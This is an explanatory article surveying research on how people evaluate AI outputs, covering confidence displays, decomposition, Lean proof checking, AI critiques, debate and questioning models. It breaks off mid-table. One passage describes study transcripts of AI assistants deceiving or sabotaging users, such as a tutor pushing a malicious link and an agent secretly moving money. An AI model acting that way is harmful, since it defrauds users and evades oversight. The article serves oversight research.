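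People also misunderstand percentages in weather forecasts. In 2005, Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues found that many people in European cities took a 30% chance of rain to mean rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the area, rather than rain on 30% of days like that one. Risk communication researchers often recommend using frequencies instead for this reason. "Of 100 answers like this one, about 85 are right" leaves much less room for misunderstanding, although the reader still has to trust that the 100 answers are similar. The Copenhagen and Meta researchers didn't test this wording.

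A survey of 1,000 American adults who use chatbots at least monthly suggests that few people seek out confidence figures. About 81% had received a false or inaccurate answer in the previous 30 days, and all but 53 checked answers sometimes but not always. They mostly searched online, read the chatbot's sources or looked at what other people had written. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common methods. Yet 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health, and 72% thought so about financial planning.

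In the experiment with 5,151 people mentioned earlier, each person looked at a screenshot of one chatbot answer for at least 30 seconds. It concerned the care of a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half of the answers were wrong. The wrong physics answer, for example, multiplied force by mass instead of dividing. The answer came with one of six displays:

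- nothing extra
- a small label giving high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent speech bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for the sources
- source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence

The researchers varied the level of confidence independently of whether the answer was correct. People rated the answer and the chatbot, then learned whether the answer was correct and rated the chatbot again. The largest significant differences between displays were small, measured in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

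| Comparison | Rating | d |
|---|---|---|
| Label above percentage | Trust, before the reveal | 0.13 |
| Source icons above percentage | Trust, before the reveal | 0.16 |
| Sources and sentence above bubble | Enough information to judge the answer | 0.14 |
| Source icons above bubble | Overall impression, before the reveal | 0.20 |
| Right answer above wrong answer | Trust, before the reveal | 0.08 |
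| Right answer above wrong answer | Trust, after the reveal | 1.94 |

People trusted percentages the least, although most of the interviewees preferred them. People rated high-confidence answers only slightly more accurate (3.77 out of 5) than low-confidence ones (3.62), a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. Even those who saw a low-confidence warning thought, on average, that the answer was more accurate than not. Right answers (3.78) were also rated only slightly more accurate than wrong ones (3.63).

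The differences between displays were no longer significant once people learned the correct answer, which is unsurprising, since an estimate matters little when the truth is known. In ordinary use, people seldom find out so quickly and may have only their first impression to go on. The level of confidence shown still affected trust, which fell by an average of 0.57 points after a high-confidence display and 0.41 after a low-confidence one. It fell most after a confident wrong answer.

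The experiment measured opinions, and participants had no decision to make and no reason to check the answers. A warning that barely changes a rating might still prompt someone to look up a dose before taking it. The results are therefore weak evidence about detection rates, but they suggest that a small label alone won't make most people doubt a wrong answer.

### One score, scored steps or coloured words

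Villavicencio and colleagues recorded what people did and what they thought. Their 192 participants, none with a medical job, answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which was wrong on half of them. One group saw no confidence information, and a second saw a bar with one uncertainty score for the whole answer. A third saw a graph of the arguments for and against the answer, each with its own score. A fourth saw less probable words marked in darker red. The screen also had links to sources and a web search panel.

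| | No score | One score | Graph of arguments | Coloured words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 48.3% | 44.9% | 48.1% | 42.7% |
| Overall accuracy | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Questions with a web search | 34.2% | no clear change | 24.7% | no clear change |
| Confidence in own answer (out of 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

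None of the displays improved accuracy. Coloured words made people accept about 6 points more of both right and wrong answers, and didn't clearly help them tell the two apart. Perhaps people were reassured because most words in a fluent answer are highly probable, which leaves most of the page unmarked. The researchers didn't select answers by how well their uncertainty scores matched correctness, and many wrong answers had low uncertainty, as they do in ordinary use.

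People who saw the graph searched the web less and were less likely to click on a source. The researchers interpreted this as a shift from independent checking to reliance on the AI. One participant explained that the tool had already summarised the key information.

The drop in searches looks less worrying when split by whether the AI was right, because people who saw the graph seem to have cut mainly the searches they didn't need. They searched on 33.9% of the questions the AI got wrong and 15.7% of those it got right. People without scores searched on 34.2% overall, with no significant difference between right and wrong answers. Link clicks may not follow the same pattern, because the paper gives very different click rates in different analyses.

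Searching less did not measurably reduce accuracy, partly because searching was of limited use on these questions. One participant who reported checking carefully and feeling very confident got only half the questions right. The groups differed in more than the level of detail, since only the graph presented separate arguments against the answer.

### A ranked list of things to check

A long answer may contain dozens of doubtful phrases, more than anyone will look up. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that lists these phrases, with the most doubtful first. Selecting one shows what might be wrong with it, such as a confusion between two locations, and a suggested way to check it.

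Eighteen people each used U-Lens on one long answer and a simpler display on another. The simpler display used the same scoring method as U-Lens but labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. Participants were asked to imagine handing the text to a teammate. They could check five items per answer, for example by opening a Wikipedia page or asking a model.

| | Support labels | U-Lens |
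|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on items without an error (out of 5) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Judgements correct after checking | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Total minutes | 28.8 | 22.3 |
| Quality of the note to the teammate (out of 5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |

All of these differences were significant except the one in correct judgements. U-Lens clearly improved people's choice of what to check, but it is unclear whether it improved the checks themselves. If people judged accurate and inaccurate items equally well, a rough estimate from this small sample is that they confirmed 3.5 errors per answer with U-Lens and 2.0 with the labels. The averages in the first row are impossible for 18 people but fit 16, so the researchers probably left two people out of that count.

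The ranking may account for only part of the benefit, because U-Lens also marked shorter passages, explained the possible error and suggested what to do, and the experiment didn't test these features separately. Participants seem to have valued the explanations because they turned a vague doubt into a question they could look up. Participants chose the recommended action in only 43 of 90 checks, so they weren't simply following instructions.

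*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) tested the use of colour to mark uncertain figures in an AI search tool's answers. The tool gave a very small cargo space for a large SUV because it used the figure for when the rear seats are up. People seldom questioned the number when it was unmarked, but they were more likely to ask a follow-up question when a colour marked it as uncertain. On two routine tasks, where the AI was mostly right and confident, accuracy was high with or without the colours.

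### When a score becomes permission not to check

The marked cargo figure and the U-Lens list both directed people to a specific claim they could check in a minute or two. A percentage for a whole answer gives readers much less to act on. The multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues show that a warning achieves little when people cannot check the answer.

Readers may miss errors in claims that carry no warning. Six of the 18 U-Lens participants worried that the list broke up their reading or narrowed their attention. One said of errors in unmarked sentences, "there is no way I would verify that sentence".

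Like highlights, warnings must cover enough of the errors to make up for this neglect. In *SpanUQ*'s figures for human judgements, the fifth of passages with the highest scores contained about 55% of the errors, and about half of those passages were wrong. In the earlier example, warnings had to cover more than 40% of the errors to help readers who checked unmarked text somewhat less carefully, and more than 57% to help those who checked it much less carefully. Even the best method in that comparison would therefore help the first group and slightly harm the second.

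Whether a high confidence score can justify skipping a check depends on the stakes. With the earlier figures for a 20-second check and a $2 loss, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above about 6.7%. The annotators for *SpanUQ* found errors in 5.8% of the passages on which the samples agreed most, so a reader could just about justify skipping those. If a missed error costs $200, the threshold falls to about 0.07%, and 5.8% is far above it. For a drug dose or a contract, readers can use confidence scores to choose what to check first, but a high score doesn't justify leaving a claim unchecked.

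## Splitting the work into parts that people can judge

*Decomposition* means splitting an output or a question into smaller parts and judging them separately. This can help because someone who can't judge a twenty-page report may still be able to judge one sentence of it. A person or a program also has to divide an answer into claims before an interface can rank them by how doubtful they are.

Suppose an AI writes a report on ways to limit climate change and recommends a campaign against food waste. Decomposition then has three steps:

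1. Split. A person or a model turns the report into smaller questions, such as how much food households throw away, how much carbon dioxide comes from producing it, and how much of the waste a campaign could prevent.
2. Judge. Evaluators check the report's answer to each question. Different people can take different parts, and nobody has to read the whole report.
3. Recombine. A rule, a person or a model turns the separate judgements into one decision about the report.

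Smaller parts should take less effort to check, and a non-expert may be more likely to find an error in them. But splitting the work helps only if an error in the full output shows up as an error in at least one part.

### Factored cognition and book summaries

An older name for the idea is *factored cognition*. The research organisation Ought studied it, and its primer *Factored Cognition* describes breaking a reasoning task into "many small and mostly independent tasks". In 2020 Ought reported an experiment on arguments about film reviews. Each participant saw a single step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. Their judgements were still enough to separate some valid arguments from invalid ones, because participants could spot implausible steps in the arguments for false claims.

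AI safety researchers saw decomposition as a way to train models on tasks that take people too long to evaluate. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried it at OpenAI on books, mostly novels, averaging more than 100,000 words. A program cut each book into passages, and a version of GPT-3 summarised each one. The model then summarised groups of these summaries, repeating this until one summary covered the whole book. Each round shortened the text five- to tenfold.

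People helped train the model by writing summaries and by choosing the better of two. They judged each summary only against the text it summarized, which was either a passage of the book or a set of shorter summaries. Wu and colleagues estimate that each judgement would have cost more than 50 times as much if people had read whole books. A reader who later doubts an individual fact can also trace it down the tree of summaries to the original passage.

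To test the model, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries out of seven. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored six, but its summaries were on average much worse than those written by people. The readers agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of the model's summaries was better. They had read the books, though, so this figure is weak evidence of how often people who see only parts would agree. Ratings for whole books were lower than for any single step, because mistakes accumulate from one step to the next.

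### Checking a long answer claim by claim

Automatic fact-checkers for chatbots' long answers use the same method as the assistant that Jain and colleagues tested. The one in *FactAlign* (2024) splits an answer into single facts, searches for evidence and labels each fact. A model does all of this because human checking is expensive; *FactAlign* cites an estimate of $4 per answer.

There is some evidence that people agree more when they judge parts. *LongEval* (2023) had annotators assess whether summaries of long documents were faithful to the originals. Some annotators rated each summary as a whole, while others marked each small unit of it as faithful or not. The score in the second case is the share of faithful units:

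score = faithful units / all units

These scores varied less between annotators than the overall ratings did. However, an average of many small judgements varies less than a single rating even if the judgements are no better, because random errors partly cancel out. If two annotators each reject a different one of nine units, both give a score of 8/9 but disagree about where the error is.

There is much less evidence that splitting the work makes non-experts more accurate or faster. Neither Jain and colleagues' experiments nor the U-Lens study isolated its effect.

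The result also depends on how the text is split. According to *Core* (2024), existing methods don't specify the best way to split text, and nobody yet knows how each choice affects the scores. The number of parts alone can make a large difference, since an answer with one false claim scores 75% if a program divides it into four parts and 92% if it divides it into twelve.

Splitting a claim can also change its meaning. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that the parts may all be true without faithfully representing the original. For example, a program might split "Sales fell because the firm raised its prices" into "Sales fell" and "The firm raised its prices". An evaluator could confirm both parts from the company's accounts, but neither includes the claim that the price rise caused the fall, which may be the original sentence's only error.

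Evaluators could also check the split itself. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), annotators judged the splits of 429 sentences on five qualities, including completeness. All three annotators gave the same answer in 74% to 93% of cases, depending on the quality. People can therefore agree fairly well on whether a split is good, but they have to read the original sentence to check it, so splitting saves them less effort.

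### The arithmetic of recombination

The simplest way to recombine judgements is to reject the whole output if the evaluator rejects any part. Let f be the chance that the evaluator wrongly rejects a sound part, and n the number of parts. If these mistakes are independent, the chance of rejecting a completely sound output is

F = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If an evaluator has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each correct part, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a correct nine-part output is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%. With twenty parts it is 64%. An evaluator who seldom misjudges any one part can therefore raise a false alarm on most long outputs that are correct. This may be one reason why splitting a solution into subproblems produced the most false alarms in Lim and colleagues' comparison of layouts.

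Now suppose that one of the nine parts is wrong and the evaluator has a 60% chance of catching it. The evaluator rejects the output either by catching the error or by wrongly rejecting one of the eight sound parts, which gives a detection rate of

D = 1 − 0.4 × 0.95⁸ ≈ 73%

Thirteen of those 73 points come from evaluators who missed the real error and objected to something else. This may not matter to a developer who only wants to block bad outputs, but someone who wants to correct the output will change the wrong part.

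This evaluator's d′, a measure of how well someone tells correct work from incorrect work, is 1.90 on single parts but only 0.96 on whole outputs. The invented evaluators in the first section, who caught 60% of wrong outputs and rejected 20% of right ones, scored 1.09 without any splitting. Splitting the work therefore improves the final decision only if it makes each judgement much better.

Other rules trade one kind of mistake for the other:

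| Reject the output if | Sound outputs rejected | Outputs with one wrong part rejected |
|---|---|---|
| the evaluator rejects any part | 37% | 73% |
| the evaluator rejects at least two parts | 7% | 22% |
| a second person also rejects the same part | 2% | 37% |

Requiring two rejected parts before rejecting the whole output works badly here because the output has only one error. The evaluator could instead be more lenient on every part, but to bring false alarms on the whole output down to 5%, the false-alarm rate on each part (f) would have to fall to about 0.6%. With the same d′ on single parts, the chance of catching the part with the error would drop from 60% to 26%.

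Reporting the share of parts judged sound, as *LongEval* does, avoids a yes-or-no decision about the whole output. But in this example, a sound output would score 95% on average and an output with one wrong part would score 89%, a difference that is hard to notice. The share also gives a wrong footnote the same weight as a wrong drug dose.

Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent. A suspicious evaluator may reject several parts of the same output. With nine parts and f at 5%, the false alarm rate for whole outputs could be anywhere from 5%, if the mistakes always coincide, to 45%, if they never do. Two people may also misread the same difficult sentence, which makes a second opinion less useful.

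### Errors that no single part contains

The calculation assumes that every wrong output has a wrong part, but some are wrong only because they leave something out. The report on climate change might describe food waste accurately and never mention heating, which could matter more. An evaluator who checks its claims one by one would accept them all and not notice the omission.

One of the book summaries has a gap like this. Wu and colleagues trained a model with human feedback, and its best summary of Barack Obama's *A Promised Land* starts with his election in 2008 and goes on to healthcare and the killing of Osama bin Laden. The best human summary starts with his childhood in Hawaii and covers his marriage and his rise in politics. Checking the model's summary one sentence at a time would not reveal that his early life is missing.

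Checking each part separately can also miss errors in how the parts fit together. One section of the climate report might give emissions in tonnes of carbon and another in tonnes of carbon dioxide. Both figures could match their sources, but adding them without converting one would be a serious mistake, since a tonne of carbon makes about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide. To find such errors, an evaluator has to compare parts with one another. Nine parts make 36 pairs, so comparing every pair takes four times as many judgements as checking each part once.

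A part may need context that the split removed. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for someone's hand for a dance. The model was given only that passage and summarised it as a request for "her hand in marriage". An evaluator at the next level compares the new summary only with the summaries below it, so they would correctly judge it faithful to them even if it repeated this error. Wu and colleagues also describe themes, such as growing resentment, that build up through many small details. Each detail is too minor to include in a chapter summary, so the final summary leaves the theme out.

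Finally, the whole output may answer the wrong question. If a family asked how it could cut emissions cheaply, a flawless report on national policy is still a bad answer. Evaluators can notice this only if they can see the original request.

### Delegating the uncertain parts to people

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested decomposition on many kinds of question in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. Their 1,886 items came from nine sources, which covered web searches, long stories, logic puzzles, graduate-level science and other expert questions. Three were sets of transcripts of AI assistants that might be deceiving or sabotaging their users. More than 420 people recruited online answered without the experimental aids, though they could use the web and other AI tools if they didn't rely on AI alone. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times, and the researchers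 took its most common answer.

The researchers dropped one set of trivia questions because GPT-5-mini got 98.3% of them right, and used 40% of the remaining items to set thresholds. On the other 952 items, the model was right 68.9% of the time and a majority vote of people was right 49.9% of the time. The majority was right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items, so a perfect rule for choosing between their answers would have added only about nine points to the model's score. The best rule based on confidence added 0.4 points, but the study was far too small to distinguish that gain from chance.

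Xu and colleagues then tried two aids on the items where GPT-5-mini was least confident. In the first, *subtask delegation*, the model split a question into parts, answered each part and rated its confidence in each answer. It sent any part rated below 80% to a person, who could also overrule its other answers. GPT-5-mini then combined everything into a final answer. On average, it split each question into nearly nine parts and sent fewer than two to people.

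The table compares majority votes of about three people per question on the 122 test items.

| Kind of question | Items | People alone | Delegation | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 20 | 9 right (45%) | 11 (55%) | 6 (30%) |
| Long reading | 16 | 6 (37.5%) | 10 (62.5%) | 10 (62.5%) |
| Logic and other puzzles | 46 | 13 (28%) | 12 (26%) | 12 (26%) |
| Graduate science | 12 | 6 (50%) | 1 (8%) | 4 (33%) |
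| Very hard expert questions | 11 | 0 | 2 (18%) | 0 |
| Deception | 17 | 9 (53%) | 0 | 14 (82%) |
| All | 122 | 43 (35%) | 36 (30%) | 46 (38%) |

Most of these differences come from only a few questions. The ten-point gain on web search is two questions out of 20, and the 41.7-point loss on graduate science is five out of 12. Only the drop on deception is clearly too large to be chance. Without the deception items, delegation produced 36 correct answers out of 105, and people alone produced 34.

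The gain on web search, at least, may have come from questions that split into independent parts, each of which a non-expert can settle with a search. For example, someone who wants to know who won the presidential election in the year of Nancy Pelosi's birth can look up the year and then the election. GPT-5-mini assigned almost half of the parts of such questions to people.

On long reading it passed on just 0.5%. Xu and colleagues suggest that the split helped by focusing attention on the relevant passages. But GPT-5-mini answered nearly all the parts, wrote the final answers, and scored the same as when it worked alone. The 25-point gain is therefore poor evidence that splitting the work helps people judge.

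The graduate science questions often required applying several expert constraints at once, such as the symmetry of a molecule and the pattern in its spectrum. On some of them, GPT-5-mini answered every part with at least 90% confidence, sent none to people, and still reached a wrong answer. In some logic puzzles, it translated each character's statement into formal logic but made no part for the hard step of working out which statements could be true together.

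### How the question about deception disappeared

For the deception items, people had to say whether an assistant's behaviour was suspicious. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click on a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini split this into ten parts about weeds, groundcover plants, keeping cats away and similar matters. In another transcript, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the 14 parts were about spreadsheet columns and payment checks. The parts followed the topic of each conversation, and none of them covered whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

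The question was yes or no, so getting none of 17 right is worse than guessing. About a third of the full set of transcripts were harmless, so even a system that labeled every transcript harmless would normally get some right. GPT-5-mini was given only answers about gardening, so perhaps it often wrote a final answer about gardening.

On the 306 deception transcripts, the confidence scores failed too. Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of calculating confidence, and all separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as guessing, with areas under the curve close to 0.50. Rescaling the scores cannot improve this. On the 191 least confident items, the best score did fairly well, with an area under the curve of 0.81.

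As a result, people judged few of the parts where they had most to contribute. The model sent them only 4% of the parts of the tutoring transcripts and 2% of the parts of the sabotage transcripts, even though the tutoring transcripts were the only source on which people alone did slightly better than the model (83.3% against 81.7%). People and the model also made different mistakes. People noticed when an assistant steered a conversation towards getting a researcher's email address, while GPT-5-mini was better at detecting suspicious links.

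Xu and colleagues propose telling the model to write parts that keep the original question, such as whether the assistant's behaviour in one section fits its stated goal. They also suggest showing people the whole conversation with suspicious passages highlighted. They have not tested either idea.

### Showing two candidate answers

The second aid narrowed the question instead of splitting it. People saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, before giving their own. On the same 122 items, individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. Majority votes improved less, from 43 correct answers to 47.

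| Individual answers that were right | People alone | With two answers shown |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI's usual answer was right (46 items) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| When it was wrong (76 items) | 19.3% | 24.6% |

Only the first of these gains was significant, and it accounts for about two thirds of the overall improvement. People adopted one of the suggestions 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but there was no sign of over-reliance by Jain and colleagues' stricter definition, because people did no worse than unaided people when the model was wrong. The display helped people recognise right answers but did little to help them find errors.

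Suggested answers seemed most useful for long texts, where they gave people something specific to look for. On tedious puzzles, people sometimes took a wrong suggestion as a shortcut. They also tended to favour the first suggestion and dismiss the second, even when the second was right.

The comparison between the two aids is harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues say that delegation caused less over-reliance because people answered the parts without seeing the model's answers, but they also describe an interface that shows the model's answer to every part. Delegation also produced little benefit that over-reliance could reduce. Accuracy stayed about the same when the model was wrong (20.5%) and, if anything, fell when the model was right (35.8%).

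### Giving the proof to a machine

For some kinds of work, a machine can check most of the parts. A mathematician or an AI can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program then tests whether every step follows from the earlier ones. People still have to check that the statement being proved is the one they meant.

Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes an extreme case. Mathematicians use groups to study symmetry. For example, the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking unchanged form a group. The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of all finite groups, which are several infinite families and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. Roughly a hundred mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. Over 24 days, staff at Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote it as 43.1 million lines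 of Lean.

In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain that Lean's central checking program verified every logical step of the proof. Nobody has to read the 43.1 million lines to know that the proof is sound. The work also exposed 34 noteworthy problems and many small slips in the published arguments, so the machine check was stricter than the experts' earlier review of the parts.

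A person still has to read the statement. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. They state that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is 3 or more. Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and can't be proved. Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

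Anyone can check that counterexample, but the statement of the classification is much harder to check. Although its essential definitions take up only about 5,600 lines, or one for every 7,700 in the proof, they define objects such as the sporadic groups, which few people understand. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that they are right. If a faulty definition had left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and no proof could exist. A definition that let in too much might not make the theorem false, so the proof might not rule out that kind of error.

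Someone also has to run the checker. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He couldn't confirm that the code compiled until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

A formal proof can be valid but prove the wrong statement, just as a report can answer the wrong question. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Of the 290 theorems that came with code, Buzzard counted about 38 for which the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from section 5. A reader without training in algebra would probably not notice the difference.

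## Critiques, debates and questioning the model

Someone who would miss a mismatch between a theorem and its code might still be able to confirm it if a second AI pointed it out. An interface can provide this kind of help by showing an AI's list of faults in the output, having two AIs argue for opposite answers, or letting the evaluator question the model.

### Critiques

A *critique* is an AI's list of flaws in an output. The evaluator sees the output and the critique together and decides which complaints are sound. This helps only if the critic names the real flaw and the evaluator can tell it from an invented one. The hope is that confirming a flaw takes less skill than finding it. In an example from *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), a program is supposed to open files only from the folder "/safedir", so it checks whether a file's address starts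 with those characters. Few non-programmers would see the problem on their own, but they can see it once a critique explains that the address of a folder named "/safedir2" starts the same way.

OpenAI tested the idea on summaries before testing it on code. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked paid labellers to list every flaw they could find in summaries of long passages. One typical complaint was that a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom without mentioning that the kingdom is in a video game. Some labellers also saw up to eight critiques from a model, with those it rated most helpful at the top. They could click a button to copy a critique into their own list and then edit it.

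With this help, labellers listed about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. They also found 45% of the flaws that other labellers had planted in some summaries, up from 27% without help. The people who had planted the flaws judged 71% of all complaints valid with help and 73% without. Because labellers with help complained more, these figures imply that invalid complaints also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

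With help, labellers reported at least one flaw in 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% without. The false-alarm rate is unknown because nobody established which of these summaries were sound. False alarms are a concern because the model wrote critiques even of perfect summaries. Its yes-or-no judgement of whether a summary had flaws was a better guide to quality than its written critiques, which suggests that the critiques left out some flaws it could detect.

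McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a version of GPT-4 named CriticGPT to review code from ChatGPT. To get code with known bugs, they paid programmers to insert subtle ones and check that an existing critic sometimes missed them. CriticGPT attaches each comment to a quoted piece of code. Human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python, received its comments as a draft to edit. They often deleted comments but seldom added any.

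CriticGPT alone caught more of the inserted bugs than unaided reviewers, who spent about 50 minutes on each program. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, raters preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. Reviewers who used CriticGPT wrote more complete reviews than unaided reviewers. They made fewer false or petty complaints than CriticGPT alone, but more than unaided reviewers did.

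A longer list is more likely to include the real bug and also more likely to include an invented one. McAleese and colleagues made this trade-off adjustable. Their system generates 28 candidate critiques and picks the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + w × number of quoted passages

where a second model predicts how highly people would rate the critique. Raising w gives longer critiques, with more real bugs and more invented ones. The researchers did not know which setting leads people to the best judgements. The reviewers could run the code to test a complaint, which many non-experts could not do, so non-experts may need a shorter list. All of the code in these tests contained a known bug, so the tests can't show how often a critique talks people out of accepting correct code.

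CriticGPT also found problems in answers that ChatGPT's trainers had rated flawless. Most of its criticisms of these answers did not lead reviewers to give a substantially lower rating, but 24% did. Without critiques, a second reviewer marked down only 6% of the answers that the first had rated flawless. This comparison somewhat overstates CriticGPT's advantage, because CriticGPT had selected which answers to criticize.

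If people struggle to judge an answer, they may find it easier to judge a critique of it. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tested this on maths problems from China's university entrance exam. An AI got 46.1% of the problems right. People who critiqued its answers reached the right conclusion 53.1% of the time, and people who critiqued an AI's critiques did so 56.3% of the time. These percentages match 59, 68 and 72 correct out of 128, so the difference between the two groups of people could easily be chance. The clearer benefit was speed. On an English exam, people took 22.4 minutes to write an answer and 15.5 minutes to assess an AI's critique.

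A shared critique may also make people's opinions more alike. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who had read the same AI critique of a conference paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The conference's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are weak evidence, but if the critique caused the agreement, adding more reviewers would not help to catch a flaw that it missed. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) analysed 320 comments from scientists on AI reviews in a pilot at the AAAI conference. Some praised the reviews for spotting technical errors that human reviewers had overlooked, while others complained that the AI had misread the papers.

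### Debates about a hidden text

In a *debate*, unlike a critique, an opponent can answer an invented complaint. The evaluator sees a question with two possible answers, reads an AI's case for each, usually over several rounds, and picks a side. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in 2018, hoping that it is harder to lie convincingly than to expose a lie. Debate helps only if this is true for the particular evaluator, who may not follow the argument that exposes the lie.

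Early experiments used questions about long stories that the evaluators had not read in full. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues had people who knew a story write one argument for a right answer and one for a wrong answer. Extracts from the story made evaluators more accurate, but the arguments did not. A second experiment added a round of counter-arguments, which didn't help either.

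Later experiments had better results. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is correct half of the time. Evaluators were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy. The debaters in that study were people. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used language models instead, and evaluators were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they saw no arguments.

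Several changes could explain the improvement. In the later experiments, evaluators saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted, and the interface confirmed that each quotation was genuine. A debater could still quote selectively, but an opponent with the same text could quote what was left out, which isn't possible when evaluators see only a single argument. The evaluators in Michael and colleagues' experiment were also practised debaters, who were probably better at following an argument than most crowd workers. Because the experiments differed in all these ways at once, it is unclear how much each change contributed.

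Hiding the text may also make debate look more useful than it would be in other settings, because an evaluator who can't see the story depends on the debaters for every fact. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Kenton and colleagues in which AI models were the evaluators. When the evaluating model had the same information as the debaters, debate was not consistently better than having the model answer the question directly.

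### Debates about the world

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. Their 68 participants, half sceptical of the scientific consensus, first judged a claim alone. They then either read a three-round debate between two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o or consulted one copy that argued for a randomly assigned side. In both cases, participants could question the AI, and it cited sources.

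| Shown to people | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Single adviser, all sessions | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Single adviser arguing for the right side | 62% | 84% |
| Single adviser arguing for the wrong side | 61% | 37% |

The last two rows combine figures the paper reports separately for advisers who agreed and disagreed with the person's first answer. A single adviser strongly shifted people's views in whichever direction it argued, and the two effects cancelled out. Debate shifted their views less, but more often towards the truth. The advantage of debate was clear among people who accepted the scientific consensus (71% versus 56%), but not among sceptics (69% versus 64%).

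An adviser that is right only half of the time is an easy rival to beat. In ordinary use, a chatbot argues for the answer it rates as most likely, and it is often right. If the adviser is right in a share p of cases, the table implies that people's accuracy would be

0.84p + 0.37(1 − p)

People's accuracy with an adviser would exceed the 70% they achieved with debate if the adviser were right more than about 70% of the time. With an adviser that is right 90% of the time, their accuracy would be about 79%, although they would still reject only 37% of its wrong answers. These estimates assume that people would respond to a reliable adviser as they did to the one tested, but they would probably trust it more. Debate may therefore suit cases where missed errors are very harmful or the AI's own opinion is of little use.

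Carro and colleagues tested debate on ten topics that few people know well. On supersonic aircraft, for example, two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 might argue over whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research. People in the debate group each saw one debate, in which each side had three turns of at most 100 words. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among people who instead questioned a single adviser assigned a side at random.

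The rise was statistically significant, but it exaggerates the benefit. The debate group had 92 people and the other group had 80. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so guessing at random the second time would have raised its accuracy by about nine points. Its final accuracy was not clearly above chance or above the other group's. Accuracy also rose by 4 to 11 points in three further groups that read debates. None of those changes was significant alone, but together they make a real, modest benefit more likely.

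Combining several people's judgements also seemed to help. When Carro and colleagues let groups vote after a debate and gave more weight to confident members, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate added nothing. Confidence was a useful guide here, since judgements held with at least 75% confidence were right 74% of the time.

### Questioning the model

A chat with the model lets evaluators ask about whatever they doubt instead of reading arguments someone else chose. It helps only if they know what to ask and the model's answers reveal its mistakes, for instance by contradicting one another.

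Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, put a question with four possible answers on one side of the screen and a chat with an Anthropic model on the other. The interface did not pass the question to the model, so participants decided what to ask and in what order. A reset button cleared the conversation from the model's memory but left it on the screen, so participants could ask again and compare the replies. One task used questions from school, university and professional exams. The other used questions about a story of about 5,000 words, which the model had received in full, and gave participants five minutes to answer.

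| Correct answers | Exam questions | Timed reading |
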